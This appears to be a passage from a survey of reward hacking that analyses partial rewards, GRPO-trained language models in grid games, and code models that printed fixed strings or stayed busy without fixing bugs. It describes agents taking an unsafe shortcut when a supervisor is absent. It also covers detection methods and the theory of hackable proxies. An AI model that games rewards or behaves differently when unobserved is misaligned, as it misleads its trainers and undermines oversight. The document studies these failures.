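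A high performance score can be misleading too. In another game, a tile may switch the agent off, and the agent should neither seek nor avoid being switched off. Qwen3-235B-Thinking scored 41.27, close to the best possible, but only because it wrongly treated the tile as an object to collect.

### Training on the boat race

Çağatan and Zhao then trained smaller models (Qwen2.5 with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters) on four of the games, using GRPO with groups of four episodes. Before training, these models did about as well in the boat race as a boat moving at random, scoring between −29 and −23 for performance and between −36 and −24 for observed reward.

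After training, the 7B and 14B models earned an observed reward of about 22 and a performance score near 0. A boat that loops throughout gets almost exactly these scores. The smaller models also learned to loop. Unlike the untrained models, the trained models had learned from the reward, but their performance scores show that they made no progress around the track.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a failure of exploration. In their account, a language model can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so it finds the loop at once and training reinforces it. The model never tries driving laps, which they call the globally optimal policy.

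However, laps and looping still earn the same training reward, 25 each over 50 steps. If a group contained three looping episodes and one with perfect laps, all four returns would be 25, so GRPO would make no change to the model.

The paper's table of results may make this hard to see. It lists a maximum observed reward of about 50, estimated from the 2017 experiments, where episodes were twice as long. A loop that earns 22 looks like a poor local optimum compared with that figure, but it is close to the true maximum of 25.

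Poor exploration may still help explain why the models ended up looping when laps would have done equally well. Looping requires only two alternating moves, while a lap requires the model to turn at each corner, so a model that sometimes misreads the grid may make fewer mistakes when it loops. Testing whether exploration is the problem would require making laps worth more than looping and seeing whether the models still loop.

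### Two routes past a supervisor

Exploration explains more in the game Absent Supervisor. The agent can reach a goal worth 50 points by a short route of 3 steps or a long one of 9, and it loses 1 point per step. The short route crosses a tile with a 30-point penalty. The performance measure always subtracts this penalty, but the agent's reward includes it only when a supervisor is present, in half of the episodes. The designer wants the agent to take the long route whether or not the supervisor is there.

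The average scores of three simple policies follow from these numbers:

| Policy | Observed reward | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the short route | 32 | 17 |
| Take the short route only when unsupervised | 44 | 29 |
| Always take the long route | 41 | 41 |

When the supervisor is present, the long route earns 41 and the short one only 17. A model that keeps taking the short route in these episodes earns less than it could, and trying the long route would reveal this. When the supervisor is absent, the short route earns 47 and the long one 41, so the reward favours the behaviour the designer doesn't want.

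Two of the three runs with the 7B model reached about 25 for observed reward and 10 for performance. A model that usually takes the short route and makes some mistakes would get similar scores, so poor exploration could well be the cause. The 14B model reached about 40 and 25. Çağatan and Zhao say that it too settled on the short route before discovering the safe policy, but a model that always took the short route could average an observed reward of only about 32, so the 14B model must often have taken the long route under supervision. Its scores are close to those of the policy that maximizes observed reward, so more exploration would not have made it behave safely when unsupervised.

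### Ending the episode to escape a penalty

The exploration account fits best in Island Navigation, where an agent must walk to a goal without entering the surrounding water. The agent receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and −1 for each step. The episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or enters the water. In the code by Leike and colleagues, the penalty of 50 for entering the water is subtracted only from the hidden score, not from the agent's reward.

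Reaching the goal takes 4 steps from the start and gives a return of 46, while reaching the nearest water takes 3 steps and gives a return of −3. An agent that wanders until the 50-step limit gets −50. An agent that can't find the goal therefore does much better by entering the water than by continuing to look.

The smaller models and the 7B model all learned to head for the water. Çağatan and Zhao read the episodes and found that the models treated water as the goal, perhaps because both end the episode. GRPO then reinforced this mistake, since a short episode that ended in the water had a higher return than a long one spent wandering.

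Suppose an agent tries for the goal and either reaches it in 4 steps or wanders until time runs out. If it succeeds with probability p, its expected return is 46p − 50(1 − p). This exceeds −3, the return from giving up, only when p is at least 0.49, or about half of its attempts. With the original limit of 100 steps, it would have to succeed about two times in three. The step penalty is meant to make the agent reach the goal quickly, but it also rewards an agent that rarely reaches the goal for ending the episode in any way it can.

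In this game, unlike the boat race, the reward would have strongly reinforced the intended behaviour if the model had found it. One run with the 14B model learned to reach the goal and scored about 45, but other runs of the same size did not. The two agents that Leike and colleagues trained in 2017 also solved the game, after stepping into the water more than 100 times. Those agents began by moving at random, so they did not favour particular tiles at the start.

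A fourth game, Distributional Shift, has lava instead of water, and entering the lava subtracts 50 from the reward the agent receives. The untrained 1.5B and 14B models averaged −52, the return for walking straight into the lava in two steps. After training, all four sizes did well. Wandering until the time limit returns −50, slightly more than entering the lava, so an agent is better off looking for the goal even if it never finds it. The maps also differ between the games, so this isn't a controlled test of the penalty, but the results are what one would expect from the rewards.

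### Attempts to make the models explore

Çağatan and Zhao tried several remedies, though not all of them on every game.

| Change | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Larger models, up to 14B | All four | The loop and the short route remained, and one 14B run solved Island Navigation |
| Comparing single steps as well as whole episodes | Absent Supervisor, Island Navigation | No change in the behaviour learned |
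| A prompt that encourages exploration | Absent Supervisor | The model explored more at first, then took the short route |
| A history of 10 steps instead of 2 | Absent Supervisor | No change in the behaviour learned |
| A bonus for varied output | All four | A small bonus changed little, and a large one made the output incoherent |

The step-by-step comparison uses GiGPO, a variant of GRPO that also compares actions taken from the same state in different episodes. It might help a learner identify which moves led to success, but not if no episode succeeds. The bonus for varied output encourages the model to vary its wording. As Çağatan and Zhao point out, finding a different route requires sticking to an unfamiliar plan for many steps, which random variation in wording rarely produces.

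They conclude that reward hacking persists despite the standard remedies. The evidence is weakest in the boat race, where they tried only larger models and the bonus, and where better exploration wouldn't make laps worth more. In Absent Supervisor, exploration could at most have taught a model to take the long route when supervised. Only Island Navigation combined a strong preference for the intended policy with a repeated failure to find it, and there they tried only larger models, the bonus and the step-by-step comparisons. None of the experiments directly set the chance of finding the goal, for example by starting some episodes next to it.

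### Partial credit for language models

Designers face the same choice when they train language models to write programs or follow instructions. They can give part of the reward to a program that passes some of its tests, or reward only fully correct programs.

Shang and colleagues compared these options in a controlled experiment. They gave Qwen3-1.7B prompts with two extra constraints on the answer, for example that it must start with a verb. One reward gave 0.5 for each satisfied constraint, while the other gave 1 for satisfying both and 0 otherwise. They trained the model with GRPO on several pairs of constraints.

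When the model initially satisfied one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the two constraints were about equally hard at the start, both rewards tended to work well. Learning under partial credit can stall if, by the time every answer satisfies the easier constraint, the model has almost stopped producing answers that satisfy the harder one. Otherwise, learning should continue, because the only remaining differences in reward come from the harder constraint.

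However, the starting rates alone don't determine whether learning stops at the partial reward. In other cases where one constraint was much easier than the other, the model quickly learned both with partial credit but failed with the all-or-nothing reward. With an all-or-nothing reward, the model also needs some complete successes to learn from, and at the earlier rate of one in 1,000, 99.6% of groups of four would contain none. The same reward can succeed or fail depending on the learner, as with the rewards that Booth and colleagues called overfit.

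*Agnostics* (2025), which trains models to program in less common languages, describes giving Qwen3 4B a reward of 1 for a program that passed every test and 0.2 for one that ran without an error but gave a wrong answer. The partial reward rose faster than the full one during training. The model often announced a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0". The models trained with this partial reward did worse than the comparison model on two sets of programming problems.

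This could happen because an honest attempt at a hard problem can earn less on average than printing "0", even though a correct program earned five times as much. Suppose that an honest attempt succeeds 5% of the time, crashes 30% of the time and otherwise gives a wrong answer. It earns 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.18 on average, while printing "0" earns 0.2 every time. Solving the problem would still earn the most, but printing "0" is the best policy that the model can currently carry out. If it learns to do that, it stops practising the skill that would eventually earn more.

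*COBALT* (2026), on training models to improve programs over several turns, reports a similar problem in preliminary tests. When the reward was the share of tests passed, models kept producing partly correct programs. The final design gives 1 for passing every test, 0.2 for passing at least half, 0 for passing some but fewer than half, and −0.1 for passing none. It also adds or subtracts a small amount depending on whether the program beats the best earlier attempt. Fixing the last fault in a program that passes nine tests out of ten now raises the main reward from 0.2 to 1, whereas under the first design it would have raised the reward only from 0.9 to 1.

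Another way to limit the attraction of partial credit is to score every unfinished attempt below every finished one. *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2025) describes this for programs that load data, train a model and make predictions. A program that fails completely gets −10, and each completed stage adds 0.1, which the system detects from messages that the program prints. A program that runs to the end generally scores between −1 and 1. With five stages, a failed program gets at most −9.5. But an agent that never finishes a program could still learn to print the expected messages without doing the work. If the learner rescaled rewards within each group, as GRPO does, a difference of 0.1 between two failures could also have a large effect.

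Limited evidence suggests that partial credit helps a beginner. In a pilot in *SecureCodeRL* (2026), the only model to pass any tests was one trained with credit for valid syntax, running without errors and producing output. It wrote valid programs for 60% of the prompts, compared with 45% before reinforcement learning. But the pilot had only 20 prompts, and the model passed a test on just one of them. Its training also started from a model that had already been through reinforcement learning with a simpler reward, so the extra training may account for some of the gain.

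*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) also recommends partial credit for models that almost never succeed at the start. Its example is a calculus problem with the answer 117. The correct answer earns 1, and 118, which results from one known oversight, earns 0.6. Other answers earn credit for the steps completed. Models trained with such rewards often repeat early steps that reliably earn credit, so the design subtracts 0.3 for repeating steps without reaching the right answer. The penalty addresses repetition, but a model that has learned to answer 118 reliably could still get stuck there, because it must sometimes produce 117 to learn that it earns more.

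### Busy but not fixing bugs

The problem also arose when Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tried to train a 14B model to fix real bugs from SWE-bench, a collection drawn from public software projects. The model could read files, edit code and run tests over several turns. It had about 280 bugs to train on, and at first it received a reward of 1 if the project's tests passed and 0 otherwise.

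The first run collapsed within 30 updates. The entropy of the model's output, a measure of how varied its choices are, fell from 0.42 to 0.03, and its answers shrank to about four tokens (words or pieces of words). In nearly all groups, every attempt failed, which gave the model nothing to learn from. Verma blames the combination of this reward and a training method that did nothing to keep the output varied.

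Verma then made several changes to stabilise training, including a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. One version also added partial rewards for the length of the output, the number of commands run, the output of those commands and the changes made to the code. Attempts at the same bug now earned different rewards, so training had a signal again. After further changes, the last run lasted 146 updates without collapsing.

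The model did not learn to repair more bugs, though. The average reward was 0.196 at update 16 and 0.181 at update 146. Only about 5% of attempts passed any test, and the highest rewards kept coming from the same bugs. Verma concludes that the four partial rewards, none of which required a correct edit, taught the model to edit files and run tests without solving the problem.

The flat average reward complicates this account. If the model had become steadily more active, and activity earned reward, the average should have risen. The model may have reached the most it could earn from activity early on, or it may have learned little. The flat average is clearer evidence of a lack of progress than of a growing habit of useless work.

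Verma also lists the small number of bugs, the difficulty of telling which of about ten turns mattered, and the limits of a 14B model as possible causes. The version that introduced the partial rewards also changed how training averaged its updates, so the runs don't isolate the effect of the rewards. Without knowing the size of each reward, we also can't tell how much more reward a real repair received than a failed attempt with many actions.

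A 5% pass rate would be useful if it were spread evenly across bugs, since about 19% of groups of four attempts would then include at least one that passed a test. But if the passes came mostly from the same few bugs, the model had almost no examples of progress on the others. Verma proposes having a stronger model guide each token of the weaker model's own attempts, so that the weaker model can learn even when they all fail. He has tested the training setup on school mathematics, where the weaker model was already almost as good as the stronger one, but hasn't shown that the method solves the software task.

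## Detecting and repairing a faulty partial reward

Verma tracked both the average reward and how many attempts passed a test, so he could tell that his model wasn't learning to fix bugs. Designers can make the same comparison in any game where they can recognise success. On a small grid, they can also check a reward before training by computing the optimal policy or searching for loops that earn reward.

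### Comparing return with success

For each episode, the designer records both the return under the reward as written and whether the agent completed the task. A high return with a low success rate suggests that the agent is earning reward in some way other than completing the task. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) similarly recommends defining the true reward and the shaping reward separately and reporting the return under each.

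A return is high only relative to some reference. In the 100-step corridor, the natural reference is the return of 11 that an agent gets by walking straight to the goal. An agent that loops throughout gets 50 without ever succeeding, so failing gives a higher return than succeeding. A fixed threshold is less reliable, because multiplying all the rewards by ten leaves the optimal policies unchanged but can push the return past the threshold.

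*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) tested automatic detectors on 15 environments, three of them grid worlds. One detector flags an episode when the ratio of training reward to true score departs from its usual value. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, the detectors found 81.7% of the real cases of reward hacking, and 78.4% of their flags were correct. About one flag in five was false, and that share would probably rise where reward hacking is rarer.

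Comparing return with success can reveal only what an agent has already learned to do. An agent may behave well because it hasn't come across a loop, or because training happened to settle on the better of two policies with equal returns. In *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026) started from a trained network and moved its weights in directions that barely affected its performance. They found policies with similar returns but different behaviour, including a reward-hacking strategy in one of Leike and colleagues' games. One well-behaved agent is therefore weak evidence that a reward is sound. A good score can also be accidental, as when a model tested by Çağatan and Zhao mistook the off-switch tile for an object to collect.

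A designer with recorded episodes can make a similar comparison before training by using the agreement score of Muslimani and colleagues. They chose this score for reward tuning because the alternatives either require the true reward or don't give a graded result. In their Hungry Thirsty study, 82% of participants preferred having the score to seeing only the rewards.

### Solving the game exactly

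On a small grid, the designer can compute the optimal policies under the partial reward and under the goal reward alone, then compare how often and how quickly each policy completes the task. The comparison has to cover every layout the agent might encounter, since a partial reward in Hungry Thirsty can work when the food is near the water and fail when it is far away.

The computation usually takes little computing time. For deterministic games with discounting, *Improved Strongly Polynomial Algorithms for Deterministic MDPs* (2021) cites an exact algorithm whose running time is proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions. Value iteration is simpler to program and often fast enough. One layout of 8×8 DoorKey has about 11,500 states, counting the agent's position and direction, the key's location, and whether the door is locked, closed or open. With seven actions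 and γ = 0.99, cutting the error by a factor of 10,000 takes about 920 passes, or about 74 million small updates, which an ordinary computer can easily handle.

When several policies are optimal, as in the boat race, the designer needs to find the one that performs worst. With γ below 1, every policy that uses only the best actions in each state is optimal. The designer can solve the game again with only those actions allowed, this time minimizing performance. In the boat race, the minimum is zero laps.

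Rewards that depend on the past require more states. For example, penalizing an agent for standing still for 60 steps requires adding a counter to the state, which could increase the number of states from 11,500 to nearly 700,000. The solution also assumes the agent knows the whole state, but a MiniGrid agent usually sees only part of the grid. A reward that passes this check may still train a poor agent, because the calculation doesn't account for how hard the optimal policy is to find.

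### Adding up reward around loops

If moves are deterministic, the game can be drawn as a map of states, with each move a one-way arrow labeled with its reward. A reward loop is a closed path on this map whose rewards add up to more than zero. The designer can find one by negating each reward and running Bellman–Ford, a standard shortest-path algorithm. A reward loop then has a negative total, so each extra trip around it lowers the total of any route that passes through it.

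The algorithm starts every state at a cost of 0. It then goes through all the moves repeatedly and lowers a state's cost whenever a move reaches that state at a lower cost. Without a reward loop, the costs stop changing after at most as many passes as there are states. In the corridor, the move from cell 2 to cell 3 lowers the cost of cell 3 to −1. The move back lowers cell 2 to −1, the next move into cell 3 lowers it to −2, and the costs keep falling. If the program records which move last lowered each cost, it can trace the loop from cell 3 to cell 2 and back. With a penalty of 1 per step, each round trip loses 1 in total, so the costs stop changing.

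Adding up the partial rewards around a loop without discounting can make even potential-based shaping look faulty. Suppose each cell's potential is minus its distance from the goal, and γ is 0.99. Stepping from distance 4 to distance 3 gives 0.99 × (−3) + 4 = 1.03, and stepping back gives 0.99 × (−4) + 3 = −0.96. The loop's total is 0.07, yet by Ng and colleagues' theorem the shaping leaves the optimal policies unchanged. An agent that loops forever from distance 4 collects a discounted total of 4 from the shaping, the same as on any other route.

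*Calculus on MDPs* gives a better test of whether a bonus is potential-based when there is discounting. A potential-based bonus has the same discounted total along any two paths with the same start, end and length. In the corridor, an agent in cell 2 can step right and then left, earning 1 at cell 3, or step left and then right, earning nothing. Both paths take two moves and end in cell 2, so the bonus can't be potential-based.

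In a game meant to be repeated, the intended behaviour is itself a loop. In the boat race, a lap has a total reward of 4, and going back and forth has a total of 1. Bellman–Ford may report either loop, regardless of which one the designer wants. Comparing average reward per step is more useful. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains that in a deterministic game, any policy with one fixed action per state ends up in a cycle. It also proves that some simple cycle, one that visits no state twice before it closes, achieves the best average. The designer can therefore search for the simple cycle with the best average and check whether it is the intended lap. The search also has to report ties, because the two loops in the boat race have the same average.

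The checks disagree on many of the cases discussed so far:

| Case | High return, low success | Exact solution | Loop totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor bonus, γ = 0.99 | Visible once the agent loops | Optimal policy loops | Positive |
| Corridor bonus, γ = 0.9 | Visible only if learning goes wrong | Optimal policy finishes | Positive (false alarm) |
| Boat race | Visible once the agent goes back and forth | Visible if all ties are checked | Positive for laps too |
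| Hungry Thirsty, food far away | Visible once the agent stays at the water | Visible in that layout | Not applicable, since thirst is random |
| Detour for a one-time bonus | No, because the agent still succeeds | Longer route is optimal | No loop |
| Island Navigation, heading for water | No, because the return is also low | Optimal policy reaches the goal | No loop |

In Island Navigation, the low success rate is the only sign of the problem, so a designer who checks only for high returns would miss it.

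### Rewards written by a language model

MiniGrid is a collection of small grid games in which an agent turns, walks forward, picks up objects and opens doors. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues asked the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 to write short programs that give partial rewards in nine of these games. They trained agents with PPO for 3,000 episodes, using ten random seeds, and measured success over the last 100 episodes.

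In the one-shot condition, the language model wrote a reward once and the agent trained on it. In the iterative condition, an agent first trained for a 500-episode trial. The language model then received its own code, the success rate, the average return and any automatic warnings, and it could revise the reward up to three times. One warning flagged possible reward hacking if the average return was above 0.5 and success was below 20%. Another flagged a partial reward that might be too weak if the average return was below 0.1 and success was below 10%.

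The table gives average success rates in percent for six of the games. In the other three, no reward brought success above 8%.

| Game | Goal reward alone | One-shot reward | Revised reward | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8 | 85.3 | 99.7 | 99.9 |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| UnlockPickup | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
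| LavaGap | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| FourRooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |

On DoorKey-8×8, the one-shot success rate averaged 58.3%, with a standard deviation of 47.3 points. That is close to the largest possible for that average, so most runs must have either nearly always succeeded or nearly always failed. The generated reward seems to have made the difference, since the standard deviation was 0.3 points when Wang and colleagues changed only the training seed and 47.5 when they changed only the reward.

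One faulty reward gave 0.02 for every forward step. The agent learned to walk in circles, collecting a high return but reaching the goal only about 5% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this reward flooding, in which frequent small rewards outweigh the reward for finishing.

A rough calculation suggests that circling was the better policy. MiniGrid gives at most 1 for reaching the goal, and the agents discounted by 0.99. Reaching the goal in 25 moves, 15 of them forward, is worth at most about 1.07, including the reward for forward steps. Walking round a square with two steps per side is worth about 1.34. The calculation leaves out any other bonuses in that reward, but more exploration probably wouldn't have helped.

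In another run, the first draft gave 0.2 for picking up the key, 0.25 for opening the door and 0.01 for every step spent holding the key, so holding the key for 25 steps was worth as much as opening the door. The agent's success rate in the trial was 29%. The model then removed the reward for holding the key and added one for getting further across the grid, which raised the success rate to 67%. A second revision raised it to 78%. The final reward dropped the continuous exploration bonuses and penalised standing still for too long. The agent trained on it reached 99%, but in a full run of 3,000 episodes, so the longer training accounts for some of the gain.

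Extra training doesn't explain the difference between conditions, though. Agents trained on DoorKey-8×8 with the goal reward alone succeeded 4.7% of the time after 4,500 episodes, the maximum total for the iterative condition. Agents given one-shot rewards reached 57.9%.

### Results that cut the other way

In LavaGap and FourRooms, agents did best with the goal reward alone. In LavaGap, they did only 1.3 points better than with the hand-written reward, which is negligible with ten seeds and this much variation. The FourRooms result is harder to dismiss, since agents did 9.5 points worse with the hand-written reward, even though the person who wrote it knew the game, and the standard deviations were only 3 to 4 points.

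The reward-hacking warning may also have done harm. In a rerun with three seeds, removing it raised success on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100%. Wang and colleagues suspect that false alarms had led the language model to spoil good rewards. A false alarm could easily occur if, for example, a reward gives 0.5 once for the key and 0.5 once for the door. An agent that reliably gets both but hasn't found the goal has a return of 1 and no success, which triggers the warning even though the agent is making progress and can't collect either bonus twice.

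But the rerun is too noisy to establish this. In the same set of reruns, success on KeyCorridor fell from 71% to 18% when a different warning, for stalled learning, was removed. That warning could never have appeared, because it needed more than 1,000 trial episodes and the trials had only 500. If a change with no effect on the procedure can come with a drop of 53 points, a rise of 29 points could be chance too. In another test, lowering the return threshold from 0.5 to 0.3, which should produce more alarms, came with a rise in success on KeyCorridor from 53% to 74%.

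A clearer case of false alarms came from HalfCheetah and Hopper, two simulated running tasks outside MiniGrid. Neither task defines success, so the program always recorded a success rate of zero. With returns of about 2,000, the warning appeared in every round, and the language model kept removing useful parts of the reward. Wang and colleagues replaced the warning with a check on whether returns were falling or had stopped rising. The false alarms stopped, but the agents didn't clearly improve.

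The main comparison also has a confound, because the prompt included a list of common mistakes only when the language model revised a reward. When Wang and colleagues removed both the list and the warnings and left only the numerical results, success fell to 68.6% on DoorKey-8×8 and 11.5% on KeyCorridor. With the list but no warnings, success was 87.6% and 70.7%. Much of the benefit may therefore have come from general advice, such as not rewarding every step.

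A stricter test gave the one-shot and iterative conditions the same instructions and advice, and started each pair from the same reward. It covered three language models and two games. Revision changed average success by −5.6 to +15.7 points, and none of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In some cases there was little left to improve; for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's first rewards for DoorKey-8×8 already gave 99.5% success.

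Revision also did not clearly beat simple selection, in which the language model wrote three independent rewards and the agent trained on the one that did best in a short trial. With selection, success was 92.3% on DoorKey-8×8 and 60.1% on KeyCorridor. Revision scored higher on both, but with ten seeds the differences could be due to chance. The 86.7% for revised rewards on KeyCorridor may also be high by chance, as smaller reruns of the standard procedure gave 71%, 55%, 53% and 40%.

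The study therefore gives good reason to try out a generated reward in a short training run and replace it if the agent fails. It doesn't show that automatic warnings lead to better replacements than good instructions or a few more attempts would. All the agents trained with PPO. The rewards could also use information such as the agent's position and what it was carrying, which a designer may not have in a less orderly game.

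### Choosing a repair

A designer who finds a fault can keep the partial reward but change its form. Potential-based shaping has the strongest guarantee, and it can also help a lot in practice. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's agents could learn when distances were used as a potential, but never with a plain bonus for getting closer to the goal.

Leike and colleagues remark that one way to understand the boat race is that its reward isn't potential-based. But replacing the arrow rewards with potential-based shaping wouldn't fix it. A lap returns the boat to its starting state, so without discounting the shaping rewards would add up to zero over a lap, just as they would for going back and forth. The designer could instead record the last rewarded arrow in the state and reward the boat only for entering the next one. A lap would still earn 4, but entering the same arrow again would earn nothing,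 and each round of going back and forth would lose 2.

Giving the reward once per episode is simpler, and the DoorKey revision above moved toward this by removing the reward for holding the key. Because the revision also changed other things, we can't tell how much this change helped. A one-time bonus can still make a detour worthwhile, so the designer also has to check for detours.

Lowering the reward works if it falls below the point where the optimal policy changes. In the corridor with no time limit and a goal reward of 10, the reward for entering cell 3 has to be less than 0.2 at γ = 0.99 and less than 0.02 at γ = 0.999. A small reward can still help, as Singh and colleagues found in Hungry Thirsty, but it can also be too small to affect learning. When Wang and colleagues removed the warning about weak rewards, success on DoorKey-8×8 fell from 93% to 64%, though this comes from the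 same noisy three-seed reruns.

When agents can learn without the partial reward, the obvious choice is to drop it. On DoorKey-5×5, agents succeeded 99.8% of the time with the goal reward alone and did worse when one-shot rewards were added. On the 8×8 version, dropping the partial reward would leave the agent with almost nothing to learn from. The designer could find out which case applies by doing a short run with the goal reward alone.

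### Making the start easier

The designer can also leave the reward unchanged and start some episodes near the goal. In the long corridor, where the goal was ten cells past cell 3, an agent that starts next to the goal soon learns what reaching it is worth, and can then learn from starts further back. Changing the starting cell doesn't change the optimal policy, because the best action in a state depends only on what can happen next.

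*Backplay* (2018) tested this on 24×24 mazes with 120 randomly placed walls. The agent had 200 steps to reach the goal, with a reward of 1 for success and a penalty of 0.03 per step. Agents trained in the standard way had great trouble learning. Agents that started from points along a demonstrated route found the shortest path in roughly 30–50% of mazes and nearly always came within five steps of it, even when the demonstrations were longer than necessary. Starting at random points along the route also worked, but moving the start back gradually made learning faster.

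*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) generates starting positions without a demonstration. It takes short random walks, first from the goal and later from positions where the agent sometimes succeeds but still needs practice. The positions these walks reach become new starts, and the walks must eventually be able to reach the real starting position. In DoorKey they couldn't do this alone, because an agent can close an unlocked door but can't lock it again, so the designer would have to add some starts with the door locked.

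Another option is to make the environment more helpful during training. Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) tried this in *Ecological Reinforcement Learning* on four grid tasks based on MiniGrid and one task outside it. In one task, the agent must pick up an axe and catch a deer. During training, they added deer that walked towards the agent, and as it caught these, only deer that ran away were left. In another task, workers at first brought the agent the materials it needed. The agents trained without resets, which makes it easier to get stuck, and received a reward of 100 each time they completed the task.

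Co-Reyes and colleagues compared training in easier surroundings with two partial rewards. One subtracted 0.01 times the distance to the next subgoal on each step and gave 1 for picking up a needed object. The other gave a one-time reward of 1 for the object and subtracted 100 if the agent dropped it. Over ten seeds, agents trained in the easier surroundings did better on every task, even though the tests used the original game. The differences were clearest in hunting and in the task with the workers. However, neither partial reward was potential-based, so the comparison doesn't show that easier surroundings would beat a well-designed partial reward.

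They also found that more random movement in the surroundings could help, without making the task easier. In one comparison, agents trained without resets in a static world solved none of the test tasks, while agents trained in a changing one solved 70%. The changes moved objects and animals around, so an agent that had stopped making progress could still meet something new. But too much change made learning harder, and a 50% chance of random events worked less well than a 10% chance.

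## What partial rewards show about specifying goals

A designer who adds a partial reward trains the agent on what researchers call a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, which would express exactly what the designer wants. In the corridor, the true reward gives 10 for reaching cell 5 and nothing else, while the proxy also gives 1 each time the agent enters cell 3.

Designers also use proxies for other reasons, mainly that they often can't write down the true reward. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, give the example of a self-driving car, whose reward would have to balance arrival time, comfort, traffic laws and other things that are hard to measure. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) likewise assumes that the true reward is too complex to write down exactly. In a small grid game, researchers know both the proxy and the true reward and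 can see where they differ.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if some change of policy raises its return while lowering the true return. Writing J for the expected return, this means there are two policies π and π′ with

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

Neither policy has to be optimal. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, the best policy under the proxy goes to the goal, but the proxy is still hackable. An agent that moves right from cell 1 only one time in ten, and then walks straight to the goal, gets a return of 4.31, of which 3.84 comes from the goal. If it switches to looping around cell 3 forever, its return rises to 4.74 and it never reaches the goal.

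Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Each policy is a fixed list of rooms to clean, and the return is the sum of the rewards for those rooms.

| True values (attic, bedroom, kitchen) | Proxy | Hackable? | Policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone; bedroom and kitchen |
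| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom; kitchen alone |

Leaving the kitchen out of the reward is safe when all rooms matter equally. To earn more reward, the robot has to clean at least one more of the other two rooms, which at least makes up for neglecting the kitchen. If the reward leaves out the bedroom as well, the robot can earn more by cleaning the attic instead of the other two rooms, which makes the house worse overall.

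Even the safe proxy gives only a modest guarantee. A robot that cleans the attic and the bedroom already has the highest possible proxy reward, so it has no reason to clean the kitchen. As in the boat race, good and bad policies can tie for the highest proxy return. The definition allows such ties because it counts only cases where the proxy and the true reward rank two policies in opposite orders.

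### Almost every proxy is hackable

The safe proxy is no longer safe if the robot can act at random. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and the kitchen, which earns a reward of 1 and is worth 2. Another always cleans the attic and also cleans the bedroom on one day in ten. The second robot earns more reward than the first, 1.1 on average, but its work is worth less, also 1.1 on average.

Skalse and colleagues prove that something like this happens in every finite Markov decision process. When the agent can use any stochastic policy, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies the same way as the true reward, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. Multiplying the true reward by a positive number preserves the ranking, and so does potential-based shaping, because it changes every policy's return by the same amount. A proxy that gives every policy the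 same return is also unhackable, but the agent can't learn anything from it.

The proof is short if the agent can choose randomly between whole policies at the start of an episode. Suppose a pair of rewards is unhackable and neither gives all policies the same return. Then some policy is best under both rewards and some policy is worst under both. If the agent plays the best one with probability λ and the worst one otherwise, both returns rise steadily as λ goes from 0 to 1.

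Any other policy has the same proxy return as the coin-tossing agent at some λ = α, and the same true return at some λ = β. If α is smaller than β, setting λ halfway between them gives the agent a higher proxy return than that policy but a lower true return. If α is larger, the reverse holds. Either case would make the pair of rewards hackable, so α must equal β for every policy, and the two rewards rank all policies alike. Skalse and colleagues reach the same result by a different argument for agents that can only randomise each action separately.

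The theorem doesn't apply to a finite set of policies, such as all the deterministic policies in a small grid. Skalse and colleagues state that a finite set always has a useful unhackable proxy with a different ranking from the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this result by adding the condition that the policies' visit counts (how often each policy takes each action in each state) must not all lie on one line. The correction matters when there are only two policies. If one is truly better, a proxy can rank them the same way, reverse them or make them tie, and none of these gives a useful unhackable proxy with a different ranking.

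Restricting the agent to deterministic policies is a fragile protection, though, because the theorem applies again if the agent may deviate slightly from a fixed action in each state. Ignoring policies with low proxy returns doesn't help either, because the theorem also applies to the set of all policies within a given margin of the best proxy return.

### Why a hackable reward may do no harm

Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward is far from certain to cause hacking. The theorem guarantees that a harmful policy change exists, but training may never make it. In the corridor at γ = 0.9, for example, an agent that learns well reaches the goal.

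The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically, so a policy with a low proxy return and a very high true return makes a proxy hackable even if no learner would find it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They suggest counting only reversals that lose enough true return, or weighting reversals by how likely they are to occur in training.

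Pan and colleagues built proxies by hand for several environments and found reward hacking in 5 of 9 settings. The strict definition of a hackable proxy can't separate those five settings from the other four, since it would class almost every proxy in all nine as hackable. Researchers still use this definition, and *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) applies it to language models trained with GRPO.

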